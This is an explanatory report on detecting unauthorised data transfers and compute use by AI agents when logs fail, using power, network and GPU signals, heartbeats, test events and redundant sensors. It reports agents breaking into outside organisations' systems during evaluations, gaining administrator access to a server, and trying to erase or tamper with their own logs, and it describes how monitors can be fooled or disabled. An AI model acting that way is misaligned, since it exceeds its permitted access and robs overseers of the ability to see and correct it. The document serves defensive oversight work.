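# Monitoring AI systems when the primary telemetry fails: indirect signals of unauthorised data transfers and compute use

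## What the primary record shows, how it is lost, and what can replace it

Monitoring an AI system means tracking what it does while it runs, so that someone can notice and stop unauthorised activity. Most monitoring relies on telemetry, the measurements and logs that a system sends out about its own activity. For an AI agent (a model connected to tools with which it can run commands, read files or use the internet), the primary telemetry consists of the log of its actions, the logs of the computers it runs on, and measurements of how busy the chips are. Oversight normally uses only these records. When they are missing or cannot be trusted, observers can turn to fallback monitoring, which means inferring an activity from indirect signals (measurable effects such as network traffic or power draw).

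The primary record is meant to show whether data left a place where it should have stayed, such as a server, a test environment or a data centre. Data crossing such a boundary is called egress. The record is also meant to show whether anyone, human or agent, used computing hardware for work that nobody had permitted.

### Weights, training and inference

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 21 billion weights takes up about 42 gigabytes. Models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Training sets the weights in a long series of small steps. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question.

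A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model computes outputs for a batch of examples. The backward pass works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the optimiser update changes the weights to reduce it. Inference needs only the forward pass, and this difference has physical effects. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single GPU and found that the optimiser update does the most to make training recognisable. They expect memory speed to limit that phase, which would explain why the current is quieter during it. When many GPUs train one model together, they also have to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which power is high while the chips compute and low while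 they communicate, repeating about once a second.

### One job and its records

Suppose a company asks an agent to fine-tune a small model (train it a little further) on customer-support tickets. The agent reads a configuration file, starts a training script on one GPU, waits forty minutes and copies the new weights to the company's storage. The job leaves traces in six places.

| Record | Who controls it | What it holds about the job |
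|---|---|---|
| Action log | Whoever runs the agent's software | The request, each tool call, each permission check |
| Host log | The machine's administrator | Programs started, logins, some file access |
| Job scheduler | The operator of the computing cluster | Account, start and end time, number of GPUs |
| GPU counters | Whoever controls the software on the machine | Utilisation, memory, power and temperature, second by second |
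| Network equipment | The operator of the network | Flow records: endpoints, times and bytes of each connection, without content |
| Electricity meter | The building's operator, the utility or an inspector | Power drawn by a rack or building, all jobs together |

Only the action log ties an action to a purpose. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of the security of open agent systems, gives a mock log entry for a single tool call that reads a configuration file. The entry records the time to the millisecond, the session, the user, the model version, the step of the agent's plan and the permission for the call. Real logs tend to be simpler. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite, while an operating system can at least make its log files append-only, so that programs can add lines but not change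 old ones.

Responsibility for the action log is often divided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the design of the log to the agent's developer and its configuration and protection to the deployer. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their logs consistent. Regulation leaves the log's contents fairly open. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify a log for an agent session. Two compliant systems could therefore keep quite different records of the fine-tuning job.

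The scheduler's records are cruder, though an inspector might well ask for them first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, lets an outsider check the record, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The fine-tuning job would appear in such a record as two-thirds of a GPU-hour.

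GPU counters record the same forty minutes in more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, read once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host. Reading them requires no access to code, weights or training data, so an observer could tell that the GPU was training something, but not that the material was support tickets. Outside the machine, the only traces are a flow record of one connection to the storage server and a rise of a few hundred watts on a meter shared with other machines.

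### Four ways to lose the record

In the simplest kind of loss, logging stops because a disk fills up, the logging program crashes or somebody switches it off. The empty log then looks much like that of an idle agent. A heartbeat, a message the logger sends at regular intervals while it is working, removes that ambiguity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that signs every call an agent makes with a credential, records each call and emits a signed heartbeat. An administrator can still shut the component down, but this leaves a provable gap.

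A record can also be intact but not cover the activity. A file edit on the agent's own machine requires no credential, so it does not pass through the *Agent Authenticator* component. The agent's own software can report the edit, and the design labels such entries as self-reported. Similarly, the fine-tuning job's action log would contain the command that started the training script but not what the script did for the next forty minutes.

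Sometimes records exist but nobody examines them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed such a case in July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had internet access because of a misconfiguration and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but began to review them only on 23 July, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. By the next day it had found all three cases among 141,006 runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. Examining records is also not enough if nobody acts on what they show. OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a running evaluation on 27 June and let the run continue, two weeks before its agents broke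 into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Finally, the watched party may be able to alter the record. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The usual defences are append-only storage and hash chains, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later change breaks the chain. These defences protect old entries, but they don't help if an entry was false when the software wrote it. GPU counters have this problem when the operator is dishonest. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that the operator's own software reads the counters and can report values that it never measured, which a better algorithm for interpreting the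 values can't fix.

### Why traffic and power can survive the loss

Sending data over a network always produces traffic, and computing on a chip always uses energy, whether or not anyone logs the activity. A current probe on a supply cable keeps measuring after the logging program crashes, as long as the probe has its own power and recorder. A router counts a connection's bytes even if the agent's software never recorded the connection.

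Probes that a cheater cannot reach resist tampering better than logs do. A cheater can edit a log without changing the activity it describes, but can change such a probe's reading only by changing the activity itself. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that this requires substantially modifying how the work runs. Some people will try it anyway, so these probes probably make cheating harder but do not guarantee detection.

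Flow records can go unread just as easily as transcripts, so collecting them does not by itself solve the problem of an unread record. Anthropic concedes that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly". But traffic can be checked with a much simpler rule. In a test environment that should have no internet access, a single connection to an outside address justifies an alarm, and a simple program can check for it. Judging a transcript takes a human or machine reader that understands what the agent was doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had some success with monitoring traffic. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system and that staff contained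 the incident within an hour.

Both physical facts leave gaps in monitoring. A disk carried out of the building produces no traffic, and data can leave inside outputs the system is allowed to send. Energy is a loose measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the principle that every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total work. But they also cite estimates for an older generation of chips in which the energy per operation varies by a factor of more than three thousand, from 0.03 to 100 picojoules, depending on the number format and where in the chip the data sit.

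Indirect signals also lack the link to a purpose that made the action log valuable. Forty minutes of high power draw looks the same whether or not anyone approved the job. To identify activity as unauthorised, a monitor needs a separate statement of what is allowed, such as a list of permitted destinations or a description of the declared work (the computation the operator says is running).

### Data that left and compute that ran

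Knowing whether there was an unauthorised data transfer rarely settles whether there was unauthorised compute use, and vice versa. Copying 42 gigabytes of weights to an outside server is a serious loss but needs almost no GPU work, so normal power draw is poor evidence that the weights haven't been copied. Low network traffic is also poor evidence that the GPUs did only permitted work, because a secret training run on data already in the building can occupy a thousand GPUs for a week without sending anything out.

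The size of a transfer is also a weak guide to its importance. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Even a complete copy of such a database would be tiny beside ordinary traffic, so its destination would reveal it sooner than its size. Quantity matters more for compute, but the kind of work the hardware did also matters, and a sensor that measures one well may measure the other poorly.

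### Who is watching whom

How far anyone should trust the primary telemetry depends on who controls it, and three situations differ sharply in this.

A developer monitoring its own agents owns the machines, the network and the meters, and distrusts the agent. The developer can store the logs where the agent has no write access, which prevents much of the tampering as long as the agent does not gain administrator rights.

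A cloud provider usually has no right to read the action log that a tenant's agents keep inside the tenant's rented machine, and it may not be able to. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that builds the agents' log in the protected memory of a confidential virtual machine, which is designed to keep the provider out. But the provider does run the scheduler, the network and the power supply, so indirect signals are its normal way to monitor, whereas for the developer they are a fallback. GPU counters are an intermediate case. They expose no customer data, but on a machine that the tenant controls entirely, it is the tenant's software that reads them.

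An outside verifier watching an operator has the hardest task. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, and they assume that the rule-breaker may be a well-resourced state. Such an operator controls every record in the table except a meter that the verifier installs. In their work on datacentre power, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that on-chip logging, taps on the network between chips and interviews with staff all require trust in the operator's hardware or people, whereas a sensor outside the chips does not. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, would rather repair the primary record, using chips whose reports an outsider can check. That could eventually be the better solution, since the reports could include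 the amount of compute used and the data used in training. But Kimpson and colleagues note in their paper on covert compute that the tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy monitoring firmware that counters would need do not yet exist.

A log's value as evidence depends on the situation. A hash-chained action log on a separate server gives a developer strong evidence about its agent, but it is nearly worthless to a verifier checking the operator, because the operator wrote it.

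### Telling a working monitor from a broken one

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives measured examples of the terms needed to compare monitors. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one GPU and fitted a detector to a reference recording of permitted activity, against which the detector compares later readings. The model was small and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the terms than for predicting performance in a real data centre.

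The detection rate is the share of unauthorised events that a monitor flags. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted events that a monitor flags, and for declared text generation this was 0.6% of five-second windows. An hour contains 720 such windows, so sounding an alarm for each flagged window would produce about four false alarms an hour. Kimpson's monitor sounds an alarm only after it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. With that rule, it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

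Monitors can also break, either loudly or silently. A loud failure is obvious. When the reference recording contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. With a different fault in the reference recording, the monitor failed silently. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so an inspector would have had no reason to doubt it. A positive control, which is a known event introduced on purpose to check that the monitor reports it, can expose a silent failure. Kimpson used recordings of openly run training as the control. The working monitor flagged every window of them, and the silently broken one flagged 0.17%.

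## Noticing that the primary record has failed

An empty log can result from an idle agent or a crashed logger. A log with forty entries instead of the usual sixty is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have been less active or a fault may have lost a third of the records. Anyone who relies on the log therefore needs separate evidence that the logger is working.

### Microsoft's missing logs

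In September 2024 Microsoft lost part of the security logs that its cloud customers use to spot intruders, including sign-in records from its login service, Entra. According to the company's incident review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected it on 5 September and two weeks later introduced a partial remedy, restarting the affected programs or servers at intervals. Some services kept losing records until 3 October.

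Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* reproduces the review's explanation. Engineers had changed the log-collection service to fix a different problem. The change could deadlock the logging program's uploader, leaving it waiting forever. The rest of the program worked normally and kept saving records in a local cache, which it uploaded after a restart. But the cache had a fixed size, and if it filled up before the restart, the program overwrote the oldest records and nobody could recover them.

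Customers' services kept running, so no outage alerted them to the problem. Microsoft said it had notified everyone affected, but Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and had not been notified. According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, Microsoft planned to add health monitoring and to close gaps in the end-to-end testing of its logging platform. Both changes would probably have shortened the three days it took to notice the failure.

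### Heartbeats and sequence numbers

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that the logger sends at regular intervals to show it is running. If the logger sends one every minute and the receiving server raises an alarm after three fail to arrive, the alarm will sound within about four minutes of a crash. The alarm has to run on the receiving server because a crashed logger can't raise one.

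Heartbeats reveal a complete stop, but they miss any fault that doesn't stop the code that sends them. They would have missed Microsoft's deadlock if they had bypassed the blocked uploader. Some products send heartbeats by design while they record nothing. In a log posted on Dynatrace Community, a support forum for a monitoring product, a deactivated monitoring program sends no more data "except heartbeats and config requests". Trend Micro reports that in its security software, an update could prevent one sensor from starting while real-time protection on the same machine kept running, so a signal from the protection module would not have shown that the sensor was recording. The heartbeat should therefore pass through the same queue as the real records.

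Sequence numbers expose partial losses. The logger numbers each record when creating it, so a server that holds records 1,041 and 1,043 but not 1,042 is missing one. If records in the Microsoft case had been numbered before they entered the cache, the numbers would have jumped after each restart that followed an overwrite, and the size of the jump would have shown how many records were lost.

Sequence numbers can't reveal a loss at the end of the log, because no later number has arrived to show the gap. A heartbeat that carries the latest sequence number solves this. Events that the logger never recorded are a harder problem. They never received numbers, so the sequence is unbroken even though the log is incomplete.

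### Test events

Someone can test for events that never reach the log by performing a harmless action and checking whether the log recorded it. This tests the whole path from the action to the stored entry, and uses the same idea as the positive control that Kimpson used on a current monitor. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work.

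How many test events are enough depends on the fault. Suppose a fault drops each record with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. One test event then survives with probability 0.9, and all of k test events survive with probability 0.9^k. The fault shows itself if at least one goes missing, which has probability 1 − 0.9^k. Setting 0.9^k equal to 0.1 gives k = ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9, so 22 test events expose the fault with a probability of about 90%. The same formula gives the numbers for other faults:

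| Share of records lost | Tests for 90% | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

At one test every ten minutes, 22 tests take about three and a half hours. Detecting a 1% loss with the same confidence would take more than a day and a half.

The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but in real faults they often aren't. The fault at Microsoft, for example, affected only some of its logging programs. If one machine in ten loses everything, 22 test events on a single machine all survive or all vanish, and the chance of noticing is 10% instead of 90%. Getting back to roughly 90% requires running one test on each of 22 machines. Similarly, 22 tests within one minute are little help in detecting losses during the rest of the day.

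The calculation does not work if the loss is selective. If the logger drops every record of one kind but no others, and all the test events are of another kind, every test event will be logged, however many are sent.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a partial logging failure in 2025 in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its login and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes the log showed only two kinds of event, the agent's creation and a general API call, and after 24 hours nothing more had appeared. They compared their actions with Microsoft's list of logged events and found that four kinds were missing: changes to an agent's login settings, changes to its logging settings, sharing and publishing. A test that only created agents would not have revealed the gap,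 because the log still recorded those events.

Microsoft restored the four kinds of record by October 2025, but in November two of them were missing again. When Datadog published its findings in March 2026, those two still appeared only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A tester should therefore try every kind of event that matters several times, and repeat the tests after a repair. If the logger records an event half the time, four tests have a 94% chance of revealing the fault.

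A list of documented events helps only if the tester also thinks of the conditions under which logging might fail. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that users of another assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, could get information from files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found the flaw by chance. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 and told him it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio warns that organisations that used Copilot before 18 August may have incomplete logs. A daily test that opened a file through Copilot in the ordinary way could have passed every time while the flaw existed.

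Test events are weaker still against a dishonest operator, who can record the tests faithfully and omit other events from the record. This is harder to do if the tests resemble ordinary work and run at unpredictable times.

### Comparing two records

Real events can serve as tests, with no need to inject artificial ones, if two systems record them independently. For example, if a cluster's job scheduler lists 400 training jobs started by agents in a day, but the agents' action logs contain only 360 commands that started such jobs, 40 commands are missing from the logs. Comparing the records by type of event can also catch selective losses that test events miss. The comparison can't catch an event that is absent from both records, such as a file edit that involves no other system.

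The two records must also have separate sources. Microsoft's lost logs included those of Azure Trusted Signing, a service customers use to sign software. Mitiga, a cloud security company, notes that the missing records led Microsoft to charge customers too little. Microsoft presumably calculated the bills from the logs. If so, anyone comparing the two would have found that they agreed, because both were too low. A customer who had counted its own signing requests would have noticed that its count was higher.

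Matching totals can also hide missing records, because some log services are designed to deliver a record twice rather than risk losing it. Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, warns that Microsoft's feed of management activity produces duplicates for this reason. If 50 of 1,000 records vanish and another 50 arrive twice, the total is still 1,000. Comparing the records' unique identifiers avoids this problem.

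### Checking the clocks

Such comparisons are reliable only if the two systems' clocks are synchronised. If the scheduler's clock is five minutes fast, jobs started just before midnight fall on different days in the two records, and the daily counts differ even though nothing is missing. A clock error can also hide a real gap, which is worse. If a clock jumps backwards, new records can be stamped with times from a period when the logger was down, filling the gap with misdated entries.

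The usual remedy is to compare every machine's clock with a common time source and to store each record's arrival time beside the time of the event. The difference between these two times is normally small and steady. If it grows, records are piling up somewhere, which could have been an early sign of a fault like Microsoft's. If it is negative, one of the clocks is wrong, because a record cannot arrive before the event it describes.

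Clock checks catch late and misdated records, but not records that never arrive. A missing record may only be late, so operators have to wait before they can treat it as lost. Datadog waited 24 hours before treating an event as missing, because Microsoft's log could take that long to show it. With a log this slow, operators who send a test event every minute still cannot confirm a loss on the same day.

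### Facebook's outage

Engineers can also know that a system has failed without being able to see what is wrong. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noticed because Facebook's DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, had stopped responding (*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*). Catchpoint's *Incident Review For the Facebook Outage* (2021) puts the first error messages shortly before 16:00 UTC and the start of a gradual recovery at 21:05. ThousandEyes, another company that measures internet services from outside, recorded more than seven hours of unavailability.

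Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance. A command meant to assess the capacity of the network between its data centres disconnected all of them, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers then lost contact with the data centres. The servers are designed to treat this as a sign of an unhealthy connection, so they withdrew the announcements that other networks use to reach them. This made them unreachable even though they were still running.

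The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate outages. The separate emergency network was also down. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres to confirm the cause, and physical security measures there slowed them down.

An AI system that loses contact with its monitors may still be running, and the same fault may have disabled the usual means of stopping it. Staff need a way to stop it that does not depend on the network they are trying to diagnose.

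### Continuing or stopping during a gap

When a check fails, someone must decide whether the AI system may keep working while engineers repair the log. If it continues, nobody can be sure what it did during the repair, and engineers may never recover the missing records. Stopping it leaves expensive hardware idle and delays the work.

Stopping can also do damage. The withdrawal of Facebook's DNS servers was in effect an automatic stop, which was a sensible response to a fault at one site but made matters worse when every site lost contact at once. Restarting was risky too. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that suddenly returning to full load could endanger equipment and cause new crashes. Facebook credits regular drills with the smooth recovery.

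Either policy creates a security problem, because anyone who can break the logger can halt the work if it always stops when the log fails, or gain unmonitored time if it always continues. The second weakness is more serious when the agent itself might break the logger. A fault in a supporting system can also be a symptom of the activity the monitor was supposed to catch. On 4 July 2026, a software package server at OpenAI became unavailable after sustained activity by the company's agents, and staff responding to the outage found that the agents had gained administrator access to the server. It is safer not to assume that a gap in the log is accidental until someone knows its cause.

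One workable rule is to compare the harm from stopping the system with the harm it could do during the gap. The gap begins at the last moment when a check confirmed that the record was complete, which may be long before the alarm, and ends when the record works again. The owner should consider what the system could do in that time with its access, leaving out whatever another working monitor would catch. For instance, WatchGuard's *2026-01-24* (2026) reports that a fault cut off part of the Microsoft 365 telemetry to its monitoring service for 56 hours, while Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working, so only activity that those alerts did not cover went unwatched.

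Whether to stop also depends on how likely the harm is. If stopping costs $3,000 an hour and the worst plausible harm is $30 million, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of that harm exceeds 1 in 10,000 per hour. Nobody can estimate that chance well for a new agent, so when the harm would be irreversible, it seems wiser to base the decision on what the agent is able to do than on a guess about its behaviour.

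If the fine-tuning job on customer-support tickets runs on one isolated GPU, it could waste six GPU-hours in a six-hour gap and produce a bad model. Someone can delete that model, so the job may as well continue. By contrast, an agent that can read 42 gigabytes of model weights and has an open connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy the weights out in 34 seconds, before a heartbeat alarm that waits for three missed messages has sounded. Any decision made after the alarm would come too late, so the connection should be closed by default or pass data only while the record is demonstrably working. The agent can often continue its calculations with the connection closed, which is much less disruptive than a full stop.

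An outside verifier usually can't stop an operator's machines, but it can agree in advance how to count the missing time. If 1,000 GPUs go unrecorded for two days, the verifier can treat all 48,000 GPU-hours as undeclared use unless other evidence accounts for them. This gives the operator a reason to keep the record working.

Owners should settle the limits before a fault occurs, much as OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Otherwise the people on duty have to work out what the system could do while they have the least information about its activity.

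## Choosing sensors that do not fail together

A fallback monitor is only useful if it still works when the primary record has failed. One full disk, for example, could stop both the action log and the program that stores readings from a current probe. A fault or weakness that disables several sensors together is called a shared-cause failure. How much protection a second sensor adds depends largely on whether the same cause can disable both it and the first.

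The second sensor can be a duplicate, such as another current probe of the same model on the same cable. Duplicates are easy to compare because they should give nearly the same reading. They protect against random defects, such as a broken wire, but not against a design flaw, which both sensors would share.

The alternative is a sensor that measures a different effect, such as a router that counts bytes. A router and a current probe have less in common, so fewer faults disable both. However, bytes and amperes have no fixed relation, so it is harder to check one reading against the other. The two sensors also back each other up only for activities that affect both. A hidden training run on local data draws current but sends no data through the router, so the router's byte count would not reveal the run if the current probe failed.

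### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose that each of two sensors is out of action with probability p at any given moment, and that a fraction c of each sensor's failures comes from causes that disable the other one too. Each sensor then fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − c)p, and both do so at once with probability ((1 − c)p)². Shared causes add cp. The total is

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − c)p)² + cp

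Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. With p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the probability that both sensors fail together is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. If the sensors were fully independent, it would be 0.01² = 0.0001, so a shared cause behind one failure in ten makes losing both about eleven times as likely. Over a year, the owner would have no working sensor for about nine and a half hours instead of 53 minutes.

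Almost all of this risk comes from the term cp, so adding a third sensor with the same shared cause of failure lowers the probability that every sensor fails only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Cutting c from 10% to 1% with the original two sensors lowers it to 0.0002.

c is hard to measure. If p and c in the example are daily probabilities, a shared failure happens about once in 1,000 days, and a six-month trial has a better than 80% chance of showing none. The owner therefore has to look for shared causes by listing what each sensor depends on. The formula also assumes that failures are accidental. A cheater who knows of a shared weakness can exploit it just when detection matters, and then the relevant probability is the chance that the cheater finds the weakness.

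### Either, both or two of three

Independence also affects how many sensors should have to flag an event before an alarm sounds. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of unauthorised events and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Alarm sounds if | Unauthorised events missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 permitted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor flags the event | 10% | 1% | 100 |
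| Either of two flags it | 1% | 2% | 199 |
| Both of two flag it | 19% | 0.01% | 1 |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3 |

With the "either" rule, an event escapes only if both sensors miss it (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), but a mistake by one sensor is enough for a false alarm (1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%). The "both" rule misses an event if at least one sensor does (1 − 0.9² = 19%), and gives a false alarm only if both sensors are wrong. With three sensors, the two-of-three rule misses an event if at least two sensors miss it (0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8%). It produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single sensor, but it needs two more sensors, and they have to be independent.

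These figures don't hold if the sensors' errors share a cause. For example, a permitted software update might change both traffic and power draw and so set off both sensors. If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, the formula above gives 11 false alarms per 10,000 events under the "both" rule, instead of one. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, the "either" rule misses 1.8% of events instead of 1%.

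The rules also differ in what happens when a sensor fails without anyone noticing. Under the "both" rule, one dead sensor prevents any alarm, so a cheater needs to defeat only one. Under the two-of-three rule, the two remaining sensors must agree, which raises the miss rate to 19%. Under the "either" rule, the system performs like a single sensor. The "either" rule is probably the best choice when the event would be irreversible, such as the theft of model weights, provided someone has time to check the extra alarms.

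### Three speed sensors and one cause

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed off the coast of Brazil, killing all 228 people aboard. The Airbus A330 had three Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and three separate systems that used their readings to calculate the aircraft's speed. According to the French inquiry's *Final Report* (BEA, 2012), the accident began when ice crystals obstructed the probes. The measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

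Separate computers did not help because all three depended on probes that the same ice could block. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the manufacturer and the airline knew of this weakness and had begun modifying their aircraft, but had not yet modified this one. Losing the speed readings did not make the crash inevitable. According to AVweb, the inquiry mainly blamed the pilots' errors, including their failure to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

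The A330's flight computers compare the three speeds and reject one that differs too much from the other two. This works well when one probe is faulty, but if ice affected two probes in the same way, the computers could reject the only correct reading. Any two-of-three rule has this weakness, including one for alarms in a data centre.

Comparison with a different kind of sensor can expose such an error. The aircraft's inertial units measure its speed over the ground without using the probes, and the onboard systems calculate the wind from the difference between ground speed and airspeed. If an A330 were flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind, and ice reduced the indicated speed to Mach 0.3, the systems would calculate a 249-knot tailwind, which would strongly suggest that the airspeed is wrong.

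Sensors that measure different effects can still depend on each other through software. The A330's stall warning uses sensors, separate from the speed probes, that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. These sensors need enough airflow to work, so the software treats their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. Blocked speed probes could therefore silence the stall warning even if the angle sensors were working. A data-centre monitor would have the same flaw if it ignored the electrical current probe whenever the GPU counters showed an idle chip.

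### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended but failed to close. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that operators were misled by an indicator light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. They believed the valve was shut, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. Staff had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, says a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position.

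The operators had other evidence. BTW Media lists hotter-than-normal drain piping, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. The commission found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed the other indications. The evidence was also hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point, losing information. Much of the data that investigators later used came from a separate recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily at the plant's startup and never removed.

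The same confusion between a command and its result is easy to build into AI monitoring. A job scheduler may mark a job as cancelled as soon as it sends the stop command, whether or not the program has ended. A second dashboard that reads the scheduler's database would repeat the mistake. A fall in the current to the chip is better evidence, because it depends on what the chip is doing. But the accident shows that people may ignore a good independent signal when a more convenient one reassures them. It would help to have a written rule that staff must treat the job as running until the current falls.

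### Seals, cameras and starting again

Nuclear inspectors have long had to monitor facilities whose operators might be dishonest. Nuclear Engineering International describes their basic method as material accountancy, which means comparing their own measurements with what the state has declared. Containment and surveillance supplement this between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records movements around it.

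The seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use complement each other partly because they fail for different reasons. A simple metal seal needs no electricity, light or storage space, but it cannot show what happened after someone opened the container. A camera can, unless its power or the lighting fails. If one stops working, inspectors can often still rely on the other. At one count, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in use. It describes their purpose as "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been.

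The equipment has to work unattended for long periods. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a chapter on safeguards techniques, gives the example of an inspector who is away for three months. The device must run without failure for the whole time, and the inspector must be able to recognise falsified data afterwards, so the chapter also calls for functions that reveal tampering.

If an instrument fails and has no duplicate, inspectors can recover the missing information only by re-establishing the physical inventory, according to the IAEA Bulletin. They have to count and measure the material again, which is expensive and slow. The same applies when a seal and its camera both fail. Inspectors also need access to the material to recount it. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and outsiders must now rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech's *This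 travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*.

Starting again recovers much less for AI. If the seal and the camera on a server room both fail, inspectors can recount the chips and confirm that none are missing, but they can't count the computations the chips performed during the failure, because a finished computation may leave nothing to measure. An inventory also doesn't reveal that a file was copied, since the original is still there. AI monitoring therefore needs stronger protection against simultaneous failure than nuclear monitoring does.

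### Finding shared dependencies in a data centre

The table below lists what six signals depend on in a hypothetical but fairly ordinary data centre. Replayed outputs are answers that a reviewer recomputes on another machine to check that the declared model produced them.

| Signal | Host | Credentials | Network | Power supply | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Agent's server | Cluster administrator | Management network | Server rack | Platform team |
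| GPU counters | Agent's server | Cluster administrator | Management network | Server rack | Platform team |
| Current probe | Recorder in the rack | Cluster administrator | Management network | Server rack | Facilities team |
| Flow records | Router | Network administrator | Management network | Network room | Network team |
| Replayed outputs | Separate test server | Reviewer's account | Management network | Test room | Safety team |
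| Building meter | Utility's meter | Utility's account | Mobile link | Meter's own battery | Utility |

The current probe measures a different effect from the action log, but in this building an agent that gained the cluster administrator's credentials could delete the action log and the readings from both the probe and the GPU counters. An outage of the management network would cut off every signal except the building meter, much as Facebook's 2021 outage disabled its engineers' diagnostic tools along with its services.

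A shared dependency is dangerous when its failure stops the sensors but leaves the activity running. If the rack loses power, the action log, the counters and the probe all stop, but so do the GPUs, so there is nothing left to monitor. An owner can check, for each entry in the columns, whether the agent could continue without it. The management network is a serious problem because the agent's server can keep computing without it.

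The problem in this example can be fixed cheaply by giving the probe's recorder its own login, a battery and enough storage to keep its readings until someone collects them. One four-byte reading per second adds up to about 31 megabytes in three months, although detailed recordings of the current need far more storage. Someone outside the platform team should hold the login, because a person who can switch off every sensor is also a shared dependency.

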